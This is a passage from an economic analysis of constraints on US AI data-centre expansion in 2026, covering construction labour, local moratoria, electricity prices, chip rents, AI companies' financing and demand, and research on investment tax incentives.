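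ABC cut its estimate of how many new workers the industry would need in 2026 from 499,000 to 349,000, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. The estimate fell because the spending forecast had weakened, not because the industry had found the workers.

Construction Owners (2026) attributes 85% of the 349,000 to data centres, which is almost certainly wrong. It multiplies the $86 billion of data-centre construction expected in 2026 by ABC's ratio of 3,450 jobs per billion dollars to get 296,700 jobs. But that ratio applies only to additional spending, and most of the $86 billion would pay people who already worked in construction. If data-centre spending grew by 32%, the rate ABC found for most of 2025, the increase would be about $21 billion, which would give 72,000 jobs at the same ratio.

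In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade group, 92% of contractors that were hiring reported difficulty finding qualified workers, according to Fortune (2026). But 94% had reported much the same in 2024, so the survey is weak evidence of how data centres have affected hiring. Fortune also reports that President Trump's immigration crackdown has cut off much of a traditional source of labour, which higher wages at a building site can't restore.

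### What higher pay buys

Electricians are scarcer than construction workers in general because a data centre needs far more wiring than a warehouse of the same size. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put electricians' median annual pay at $62,350 in May 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that construction workers who moved to data-centre sites often earned 25% to 30% more than before.

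Developers can easily afford this. More than 6,000 people were working at the Abilene campus in Texas in autumn 2025. Suppose that 6,000 worked there for the whole two and a half years of construction, which is probably too many, and that each cost $100,000 a year:

**6,000 × 2.5 × $100,000 = $1.5 billion**

A 1.2 GW campus costs about $36 billion including its computers, and labour on the site is around 4% of that. Raising all site workers' pay by 30% would add a little over 1% to the total cost.

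Higher pay produces new electricians slowly. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in 2026 because of the boom will qualify in 2030 or 2031. Apprentices do useful work before then, but only under supervision, which takes up some of a qualified electrician's time. The BLS expects the number of electricians to grow by 9% between 2024 and 2034, or less than 1% a year. The National Association of Home Builders' *Young Adults Report More Interest in the Construction Trades* (2026) found growing interest among young people, who may be responding to higher pay but have yet to train.

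In the meantime, developers bring in workers from elsewhere. Abilene has only about 130,000 residents and could not have supplied 6,000 builders. Contractors pay travelling crews a daily allowance for lodging, and union electricians can sign up for work through a branch in another state. This lets one town grow quickly by drawing on the whole country, but it increases the national supply of labour only where it brings people out of unemployment or persuades them to work longer hours.

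Factory-built modules are more promising. A manufacturer assembles an electrical room's switchgear, batteries and cabling on a steel frame and tests them before shipping the module to the site for connection. The factory can train workers for a few repeated tasks and doesn't have to be near the data centre. SynMax credits modular designs with part of the recent improvement in construction times. McKinsey estimated in 2019 that modular building could shorten projects by 20% to 50%, although it was writing mostly about homes and hotels. Workers still have to install the modules and connect the power, so modules ease the shortage of electricians without ending it.

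### Blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) report found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, gives $68 billion for the second quarter. This isn't necessarily a decline, because the headline figure covers blocked projects, while the first-quarter figure also includes delayed ones.

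The $130 billion is hard to convert into gigawatts because the announced project values may not include the computers. If they do, it would buy about 3.4 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt, which would be a minor setback. If they don't, it could be more than 10 GW, or about a year's construction at the 2025 rate.

Many of the projects might never have opened anyway, because developers often propose several sites when they plan to build only one. SemiAnalysis counts over a terawatt (1,000 GW) of requests in the queues for large users, most of them highly speculative.

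Opposition had not visibly slowed total data-centre construction by mid-2026. In *Data Center Report*, Guckes and Bell (2026), economists at the data firm ConstructConnect, put construction starts at $81.5 billion for the first half of 2026, against $72.5 billion in all of 2025. Some of the increase is inflation, and January and June account for nearly 60% of the half-year figure, so it would be unwise to double it to estimate the full year. Capacity under construction in the main markets had also risen to a record 7.5 GW, reversing the decline in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026).

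Most of the serious restrictions came after June, however, and will mainly affect sites due in 2028 or later.

### Moratoria and the November votes

New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more (Linklaters, 2026). Her office says the pause will last up to a year, but the order itself sets no such limit (Jones Day, *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

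Texas matters more because developers are building so much there. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and ERCOT stopped giving sites of 75 MW or more approval to draw power. Abbott paused environmental permits in September. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the state was issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals, so press reports that month that Texas had lifted its freeze were only half right.

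Money helps developers get round the Texas pause, which exempts projects that bring their own power, as Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. The audit might also help serious developers. ERCOT has excluded 373 proposals totalling 302 GW from its first group study, which should leave engineers with fewer speculative projects to consider. But Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

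Local governments have acted faster than states. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of at least 26 bans, pauses or resolutions passed or proposed in California between June and October. In North Carolina, more than 30 local governments have paused new projects since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that local governments generally choose pauses because courts would probably strike down a permanent ban on a lawful business.

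On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some are much milder than a ban, applying only above a threshold such as 25 MW or for a period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. But a 25 MW limit rules out the kind of campus that AI companies now want. Owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors, according to the same article.

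These votes took place where somebody had already organised a campaign, so they don't show what the average town would do. National polls are a better guide. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre, compared with 53% for a local nuclear plant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at only 49% that spring, probably in large part because its respondents could choose a neutral answer. By early summer, opposition in the same survey had risen to 61%. People who used AI heavily were almost as opposed as people who never used it.

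### Do payments win approval?

Developers' gifts have a poor record of winning local support. The companies behind an OpenAI Stargate site near Saline, Michigan, offered the city $10 million, but Marl, a city official, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the offer hadn't changed how people felt. In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns.

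The township's board and planning commission both rejected the Saline project, but it went ahead because the developer sued and the township settled (Fortune, 2026). A small township can't easily risk a long case against such a rich opponent. Money can buy permission this way, but only where the law gives the developer a decent case.

Even a generous formal agreement may not get a data centre built. The village of DeForest, Wisconsin, negotiated a guaranteed $1.2 billion of taxable property, worth about $12 million a year to local public bodies, and tens of millions of dollars for its river, housing and other needs. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that nobody built the data centre. But Lancaster, Pennsylvania, reached a deal with three developers, who promised $20 million, clean energy and strict limits on water use, according to World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*.

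Campaign spending did no better in November. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 but won only one of the contests, according to an activist group's estimate in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

But these sums are tiny by the industry's standards. Lancaster's $20 million is about one day's depreciation on a finished gigawatt site without power. A developer could offer 10,000 residents $100,000 each for $1 billion, less than 3% of the cost of a $38 billion site. Nobody seems to have tried anything like this, so the failures show only that small payments don't work.

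Large payments might also backfire. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss village that the government was considering for a nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to 25%. Some people who would accept a burden as a civic duty don't want to be seen selling their consent, and others take the offer as a sign of danger.

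If households object to paying for the grid equipment that data centres need, developers can pay for it instead. A draft contract in Texas, for example, would make large users pay the full cost of their connection equipment. This is fairer than charging households, but it wouldn't compensate them if data centres also raised electricity prices across the region. Money also can't settle every objection. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources like water and energy, while others worried about noise, traffic or AI itself.

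### Moving somewhere else

A developer that fails in one town can try the next. Two North Carolina legislators argued against moratoria on these grounds, saying that the data centres would go to Virginia or overseas. People in Aurora, Colorado, celebrated in November when Vantage abandoned a 500 MW project, and the city council passed a moratorium that evening. Residents then learned that, hours before the moratorium began, Microsoft had applied to build another data centre nearby, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

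Moving a project takes time because the new site needs its own land, permits and power. The developer QTS gave up a 2,100-acre site in Virginia in July after years of planning, according to S&P Global (2026). Some projects may be moving abroad. North America's share of the power planned for new giant sites fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Opposition may have contributed to the fall, but so may power shortages or larger plans in other regions.

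Data centres may end up in the places least able to refuse them. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) found that successful opponents tended to live in slightly whiter and richer places than average, and that almost no poorer communities appeared among the recorded successes. When developers move refused projects to poorer communities, they keep the national total up but shift the burden onto those communities. Relocating gets harder as more places refuse, just as travelling crews are harder to find when every state is building.

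### Why one industry can grow faster than all of them

Suppose an industry uses a share *s* of some input, such as electricians. When it offers higher pay, it gains workers in two ways: more people enter the trade, and other employers make do with fewer. Let *η* be the elasticity of the total supply of electricians, and *ε* the size of other employers' response to a higher wage. The elasticity of supply that this one industry faces is then:

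**elasticity = [η + (1 − s) × ε] ÷ s**

With invented but plausible values of 0.2 for *η* and 0.5 for *ε*:

| Industry's share of the input | Elasticity it faces |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.2 |

A small industry can therefore expand easily even though the total number of workers barely responds to higher pay. As it grows, there are fewer workers left to hire from other industries, and if it employed every electrician, it could grow only as fast as people entered the trade. Data centres can employ a small share of electricians nationally but a very large share in a single county, which is why travelling crews help so much.

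Construction fits this pattern. Non-residential specialist contractors, who include electricians, added 95,000 jobs in about a year and a half from August 2024. Total construction employment hardly grew, so other parts of the industry must have lost workers. ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, says data centres' higher pay has worsened labour shortages on apartment, factory and healthcare projects.

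Yet data centres seem to have mostly filled a gap left by other customers, outbidding them mainly for electricians and a few other trades. High interest rates and half-empty offices had already reduced demand for other buildings, and Construction Dive (2026) reports that data centres have been propping up non-residential construction. Most other builders probably weren't outbid for workers, since that should have pushed up wages across the industry, and construction wages grew at an ordinary pace. Data centres would have had less room to grow if the whole economy had been busy.

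Memory is a clearer case of outbidding. Prices soared while other buyers got less, and data centres took some of the chips that would have gone into phones. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. In February 2026, the market-research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13% that year, mainly because of the memory shortage.

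### PJM's auctions and household bills

Electricity customers in the PJM region, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, are paying more partly because data centres are competing with them for the same power plants. PJM's capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion in the previous auction. PJM has to buy enough capacity to meet its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve, so even a small shortage can raise the price sharply. Every plant it selects in an area gets the same price, so most of the extra money went to plants that already existed.

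In most of the region served by the grid operator PJM, the price of generating capacity rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. The next auction, a year later, attracted about 2.7 GW of new plants and upgrades, or 2% of the capacity PJM bought. Dividing 2% by the 830% rise in price gives a supply elasticity of about 0.002. A year is far too short to build a power plant, even without the wait for a grid connection, but customers still paid the higher price.

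PJM serves about 67 million people, so the extra $12.5 billion comes to about $187 per person. Businesses pay much of it. If households use about 40% of the electricity and pay in proportion, their share is about $75 per person a year. The effect varied by state. New Jersey's regulator announced that typical household bills would rise 17% to 20% from June 2025, and blamed the increases mainly on the auction.

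PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction without data centres and found that it would have cost $9.3 billion less, which would make data centres responsible for about 63% of the bill. But the calculation removed all data centres, from those that had been running for years to those that existed only in forecasts, so it doesn't measure what the AI boom alone added.

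At the same time, PJM began to give gas plants less credit for reliability after many failed in a winter storm, and it did not count two Maryland plants that were staying open under special contracts. In earlier reports, the monitor attributed billions of dollars of the increase to these choices too. Each effect is larger when supply is already tight, so the estimates overlap and add up to more than the whole increase. The $2.2 billion starting point was also unusually low, since PJM's auction for the year beginning in 2021 had cost about $9 billion.

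Defenders of data centres can also point to a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, which found that retail electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where electricity use grew faster. A new customer on a grid with spare capacity helps pay for existing lines and power plants, but once that capacity runs out, a new customer raises the price for everybody. Both findings can therefore be right, and PJM's recent auctions fit the second case. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* summarises a 2026 Cornell University study of four major American grids that found something similar. Wholesale prices rose most where grids were already stretched, and the costs fell hardest on poorer rural households.

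Data centres are very likely the largest single cause of PJM's higher prices, although $9.3 billion is too precise a figure for their share.

### Expanding all manufacturing at once

Factories employed about 12.7 million Americans in early 2026, and about 7.5 million people were unemployed. Doubling manufacturing at the same output per worker would take every unemployed person and another 5 million people from other jobs. In principle, the 5 million could come from shops, offices and restaurants, since manufacturing employs only about 8% of American workers. But few of them could wire a factory or run a forge without training, and service would suffer where they now work.

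The specialised inputs would run out first. Manufacturers and their builders already use nearly all of the country's castings, machine tools and industrial electricians, so their share in the formula is close to 100%. One factory can outbid another, but factories as a whole can expand only as fast as the supply of these inputs grows. Imports would help as long as other countries weren't expanding rapidly too. Steel that goes into a new foundry isn't available for cars, so a rapid expansion would at first leave less for consumers.

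The growth of data centres since 2023 is therefore an optimistic guide to how fast manufacturing as a whole could expand. Data centres grew while construction of offices and warehouses was declining, they used memory chips that would otherwise have gone into phones, and their developers could go elsewhere when a town objected. A general expansion would need sites in many more of the towns that object, although a factory offering a thousand permanent jobs may face less opposition than a data centre offering a hundred.

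## Are demand and finance ever the limit?

Shortages of turbines, electricians and building permits slow construction only while customers want more data centres than builders can finish. Turbine and chip makers have held back from expanding partly because they doubt that demand will last, so buyers might get more built by making larger and longer commitments. Whether they do so depends on how scarce computing is now and whether they can borrow the money.

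### Signs of scarcity in 2026

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that they were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers their allowance would run down faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using it. Meanwhile, OpenAI was closing Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding assistant surged.

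Usage limits alone don't prove a shortage. Subscribers pay a flat fee, and someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much, so the company would need limits even if it had spare computers. But Anthropic tightened its limits suddenly, which suggests a shortage. Lennart Heim, who researches the supply of computing power, told the magazine that AI companies currently prefer limits to higher prices, so subscription prices probably understate the shortage.

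Rents for AI chips are better evidence. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as better chips arrived. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. The rent for a newer chip, the B300, rose by 70% in about a year, to $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The causes were rising demand and higher memory prices, which made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

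Buildings were scarce too. In the eight main North American markets, the vacancy rate was only 1.4% in mid-2026, even though supply had grown by a third in a year. Tenants had already leased 80.4% of the space under construction, up from 74.3% a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) puts the unleased remainder at less than 1,500 MW, or about six months' supply.

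*Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) gives even higher figures from the property firm JLL, which counts 66 GW under construction across North America, 95% of it committed. JLL also found that customers took 25 GW in the first half of 2026. That is more than twice what SynMax estimates the United States completed in all of 2025, so JLL must be counting leases on unfinished buildings.

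High pre-leasing is ambiguous, because it would also occur if developers refused to start a building without a tenant. There is some evidence that they are reluctant to build without one. JLL's head of data-centre research says developers keep rents competitive to win commitments years in advance, and rents have risen by only about 9% a year, which is slow for a market that is almost full. But plenty of tenants are willing to commit. Most of those signing leases in 2026 were signing for space due in 2028, and CBRE's research head advises clients to start looking three years ahead, according to Channel Dive. CBRE thinks power, infrastructure and approvals are what hold developers back.

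### How Anthropic's suppliers helped it borrow

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (usually recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly in 2026.

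About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, and the racks that hold them. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to leasing the racks for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages. The lenders pay it out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.
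3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a chip company that profits from each TPU system, can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks. It then covers what the guaranteed lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The separate company keeps the lease, the racks and the debt together, so lenders know exactly what they have a claim on. Broadcom can also cap what it might owe, and doesn't have to borrow the purchase price itself. The lenders fall into three groups:

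| Group | Amount lent | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. That gap overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders also get their money back first.

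The gap gives a rough idea of how risky Anthropic seemed. If the B lenders would lose everything in a default, an extra 2.75% a year would make up for a yearly default risk of about 2.75%, or 13% over five years. If they would recover half their money, the same extra interest would make up for a five-year risk of about 25%. Lenders usually want to be paid for uncertainty too, so their own estimates of the risk were probably lower. They seem to have thought Anthropic would probably pay, but there was a real chance it wouldn't.

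A higher interest rate adds more to a site's costs than expensive electricity does. On a $38 billion site financed entirely with debt, a rate 2.75 percentage points higher would add about $1 billion to the first year's interest, twice as much as doubling the electricity price would add to costs. A company with fast-growing sales could still afford the extra interest.

Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. This works out to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing equipment, so debt must be covering most of the construction. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, lenders charge 7.75% interest at one site, Lake Mariner. Epoch AI thinks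 the rate partly reflects the risk of construction delays, in which case slow building also makes borrowing more expensive.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. This is convincing for early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May, which should have made lenders more confident. Loans were also available to data centres whose tenants lacked a strong credit rating, at rates 2 to 3 percentage points higher, according to JLL.

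But only 13% of the $34.5 billion came from lenders who relied only on Anthropic and the racks. The rest depended on Broadcom, whose capacity to guarantee other companies' debts is limited. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. At about $29 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's guarantees could reach $580 billion, although its exposure falls as customers pay. Finance on that scale will probably require lenders to trust AI companies without a guarantor.

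### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. The figures come from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. In October, OpenAI told investors to expect at least $70 billion by year-end, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

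OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly from 2027 to 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet but expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the money would last just under three years, and OpenAI will burn cash faster if it honours its commitments. It was also struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, even after lowering the valuation it asked for.

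Two months is a short time, and sales had jumped in September after OpenAI released its GPT-6 model. People familiar with the company's finances mostly blamed the weaker sales on the poor reception of the next model, GPT-6.2. Some customers may have chosen a competitor. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever, so investors were still willing to fund AI. If OpenAI orders less capacity, another company may take it, as Microsoft did when OpenAI dropped its Abilene expansion.

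However, the slowdown may not be confined to OpenAI. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that two outside measures of AI spending, from the payments company Ramp and the model marketplace OpenRouter, had also stopped growing. The price per unit of AI use had fallen, and customers hadn't increased their use enough to offset this.

### Why did chip rents fall in November?

Rents for AI chips also began to fall. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that multi-year rents dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, but this figure, the steepest reported, came from a single executive at a company that runs AI models for customers. Broader measures fell much less. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and a related Nvidia product dropped by 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. On the index cited in The Business Times, the B300 still cost 58% more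 in late November than a year before.

New American export rules probably caused much of the fall in chip rents. Asian data centres that had expected to serve Chinese companies had to look for customers in the United States instead, which increased supply there without any fall in American demand. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) also mentions higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. A shortage of buildings could leave servers unsold, but it should raise the rent on chips already running, so it can't explain the fall.

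Some buyers had ordered more than they needed. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Yet Elon Musk said that rents were still rising for large blocks of well-connected chips and falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000. His company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents out chips, so he has an interest in high prices, but he was also publicly asking to rent more. The market may have had too many small clusters and too few large ones.

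### What a wrong forecast would cost

A buyer has to order computing before it knows whether its revenue will cover the bill, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion. Two more years of that growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and because a data centre takes a year or two to build, Amodei would have to order the computing for that revenue immediately. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company.

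A slightly larger error would be much worse. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion after two years, leaving a gap of $750 billion. Amodei therefore ordered less than he might be able to sell, and accepted that Anthropic could run short.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, OpenAI, which had spent far more freely, said it would double its own usage limits. Anthropic's shortage was therefore partly a result of its earlier caution in ordering computers. Its customers would have noticed the same shortage if slow construction had been the only cause.

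Buyers can reduce the risk by signing contracts they can cancel. SpaceX lets Anthropic and Google cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips, which left SpaceX looking for a new tenant. Short contracts move the risk to the owner of the chips, who then has the same reason to be careful about building more. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes futures contracts on chip rents, which could spread the risk more widely but were still awaiting regulatory approval in November.

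Overbuilding is a smaller danger for power companies than for owners of AI chips. McKinsey's *Powering AI* concludes that building too much generating capacity is unlikely and that the United States will probably be short by 30 to 55 GW by 2030. McKinsey expects demand to rise by about 120 GW while 50 to 75 GW of old plants close. Spare capacity and new plants already committed can supply only about 140 GW of the total needed. If data centres need less power than expected, the new plants can replace old ones. AI chips have no comparable second use and lose value as better ones arrive.

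By McKinsey's own figures, however, requests for grid connections add up to nine times the growth in data-centre demand it expects by 2030, and even the projects with contracts or a high chance of going ahead add up to twice that growth. When an Ohio utility made large users accept stricter terms, requests fell from 30 GW to under 6 GW. McKinsey's forecast also assumes moderate shortages of equipment and infrastructure, so it is partly an estimate of how much developers can build, and is weak evidence of how much customers would buy if nothing held construction back.

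### One large order or two stages

Suppose an AI company can order 2 GW of data centres now, or order 1 GW and decide about the second when the first opens. Each gigawatt costs $40 billion and takes two years to build. The first will bring in $70 billion over its life, after running costs. The second will bring in $70 billion if demand is strong but only $10 billion if it is weak. Opening the second gigawatt late loses $10 billion for each year of delay. Ignoring interest, the profits in billions are:

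| | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 2 GW now | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Order in two stages | $40 | $30 | $35 |

If strong and weak demand are equally likely, ordering in two stages is better. The company gives up $20 billion if demand is strong, but avoids losing $30 billion on an unwanted gigawatt if it is weak. A single large order is better only if the chance of strong demand is above 60%, and a company that could go bankrupt would want a higher chance than that.

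If demand turns out to be strong, the second gigawatt opens after four years instead of two. In the third year, customers want 2 GW but only 1 GW exists. Builders finished the ordered capacity on time, and a larger order would have produced more.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* applies the same reasoning to the whole industry, since it assumes that investors wait for the results of one step before funding the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI thinks a tenfold increase at a time is more realistic. In that case:

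**yearly growth = size of each step ^ (1 ÷ years per step)**

The years per step include both the lead time and the time needed to judge the results. If each step is tenfold and judging it takes six months, then:

| Lead time | Years per step | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 10 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| 2 years | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 4 years | 4.5 | 1.7 times |

Slow construction reduces orders as well as delaying them, because buyers wait longer for the evidence that would justify the next order. Faster construction would speed up expansion even if each order were no larger.

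Slow construction also makes waiting more expensive. If a gigawatt took three years to build in the example, waiting would cost $30 billion, and at even odds the company would do equally well with either plan. If construction took even longer, the company should order everything at once, provided the odds stayed the same. They might not, because demand is harder to predict five years ahead than two. The tenants who signed in 2026 for space in 2028 evidently thought waiting was the greater risk.

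So far, buyers have not slowed down as Epoch AI expected. Its argument started from OpenAI's spending on computing, which had grown 2.2 times in a year by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Companies have been ordering their next sites before the last ones open, and borrowing with their suppliers' help has made that easier. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat and it postpones some of the $750 billion, that would be the first large example of a buyer waiting for results.

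### Which limit applies over what period?

Over a few months, construction limits the industry as a whole, because new orders can't add buildings that quickly. A single company can still grow by taking capacity from others. The five AI developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which left plenty for companies to bid for. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre. Demand can also fall much faster than supply, so a few months of weak demand could leave chips idle while builders are still finishing the next sites.

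Over the next two to three years, construction is probably still the tighter limit for large, creditworthy buyers. They have already claimed most of what will open by 2028, and vacancy rates are close to zero. A lack of finance may stop smaller companies first, particularly those without a supplier willing to guarantee their debts. If rents keep falling through 2027 and tenants start handing back large sites as well as small ones, demand will have become the limit sooner than expected.

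Over longer periods, demand and finance matter more. Factories and power companies can expand by 2030 or soon after, but only if they receive orders well before then. The investment needed also becomes very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, partly because the company has taken a larger share of the world's supply. Once the leading companies use most of that supply, keeping up the same growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year. Doubling alone would take annual investment from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of US GDP in 2026.

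Nobody could finance such an expansion for long unless AI was also making the economy grow much faster. Amodei expects AI companies to have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, which would pay for a large part of it. If revenue stays in the hundreds of billions, buyers will have to slow their orders, even if manufacturers could by then supply much more.

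## Do investment incentives produce more factories or higher prices?

A tax break for buying machines acts like a small demand shock. American governments have introduced, changed and withdrawn such breaks since the early 1960s, so economists have decades of data on how suppliers respond.

### The dispute over equipment prices

The best-known evidence for higher prices is a 1998 study by the economist Austan Goolsbee. He studied the investment tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of a machine's price from its tax bill. A 10% credit on a $1 million machine, for example, is worth $100,000. Goolsbee compared the prices and tax treatment of 22 types of equipment between 1962 and 1988, and estimated that a 10% credit raised prices by 3.5% to 7% for several years. At 7%, most of the subsidy went to the sellers. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition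 from imports.

Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, disagreed. If companies can import machines at a world price, a tax break in one country shouldn't raise that price much. They found that equipment prices in 12 rich countries moved together almost one for one between 1971 and 1992. The United States was an exception, possibly because its statisticians make larger adjustments for improvements in computers. Changes in a country's tax rules had no visible effect on the prices its companies paid.

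They also reanalysed Goolsbee's American data. They found the same strong relationship that he had between the level of prices and the level of the tax incentive, but it disappeared when they compared year-to-year changes instead. Both series had drifted over the decades, and drifting series often look related even if neither affects the other.

Hassett and Hubbard thought a 7% price rise was implausible. They estimated that a 10% credit would raise American demand for equipment by about 6%. The United States accounted for about 21% of world investment, so world demand would rise by little more than 1%. On their numbers, a 7% price rise would be impossible in a single world market, because foreign buyers, who don't get the credit, would cut their purchases by about 4%, and the world's manufacturers would sell less at a higher price.

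Goolsbee's upper estimate therefore makes sense only if the American market was largely separate from the rest of the world, as it was in the 1960s. Imports were less than 5% of American equipment investment in 1967 but more than half by 2015, according to *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2017).

Goolsbee may also have mistaken the effect of rising costs for an effect of tax incentives. Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, found that the incentives tended to coincide with changes in equipment manufacturers' input costs. After he allowed for those costs, the incentives had no visible effect on equipment prices.

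### What a temporary tax break did

House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, studied a tax break called bonus depreciation. Companies normally deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable profit over several years. A 2002 law let them deduct 30% immediately, and a 2003 law raised this to 50%, but only for investments made by the end of 2004. Companies deducted the same total but got the tax saving sooner, which helped most with long-lived equipment.

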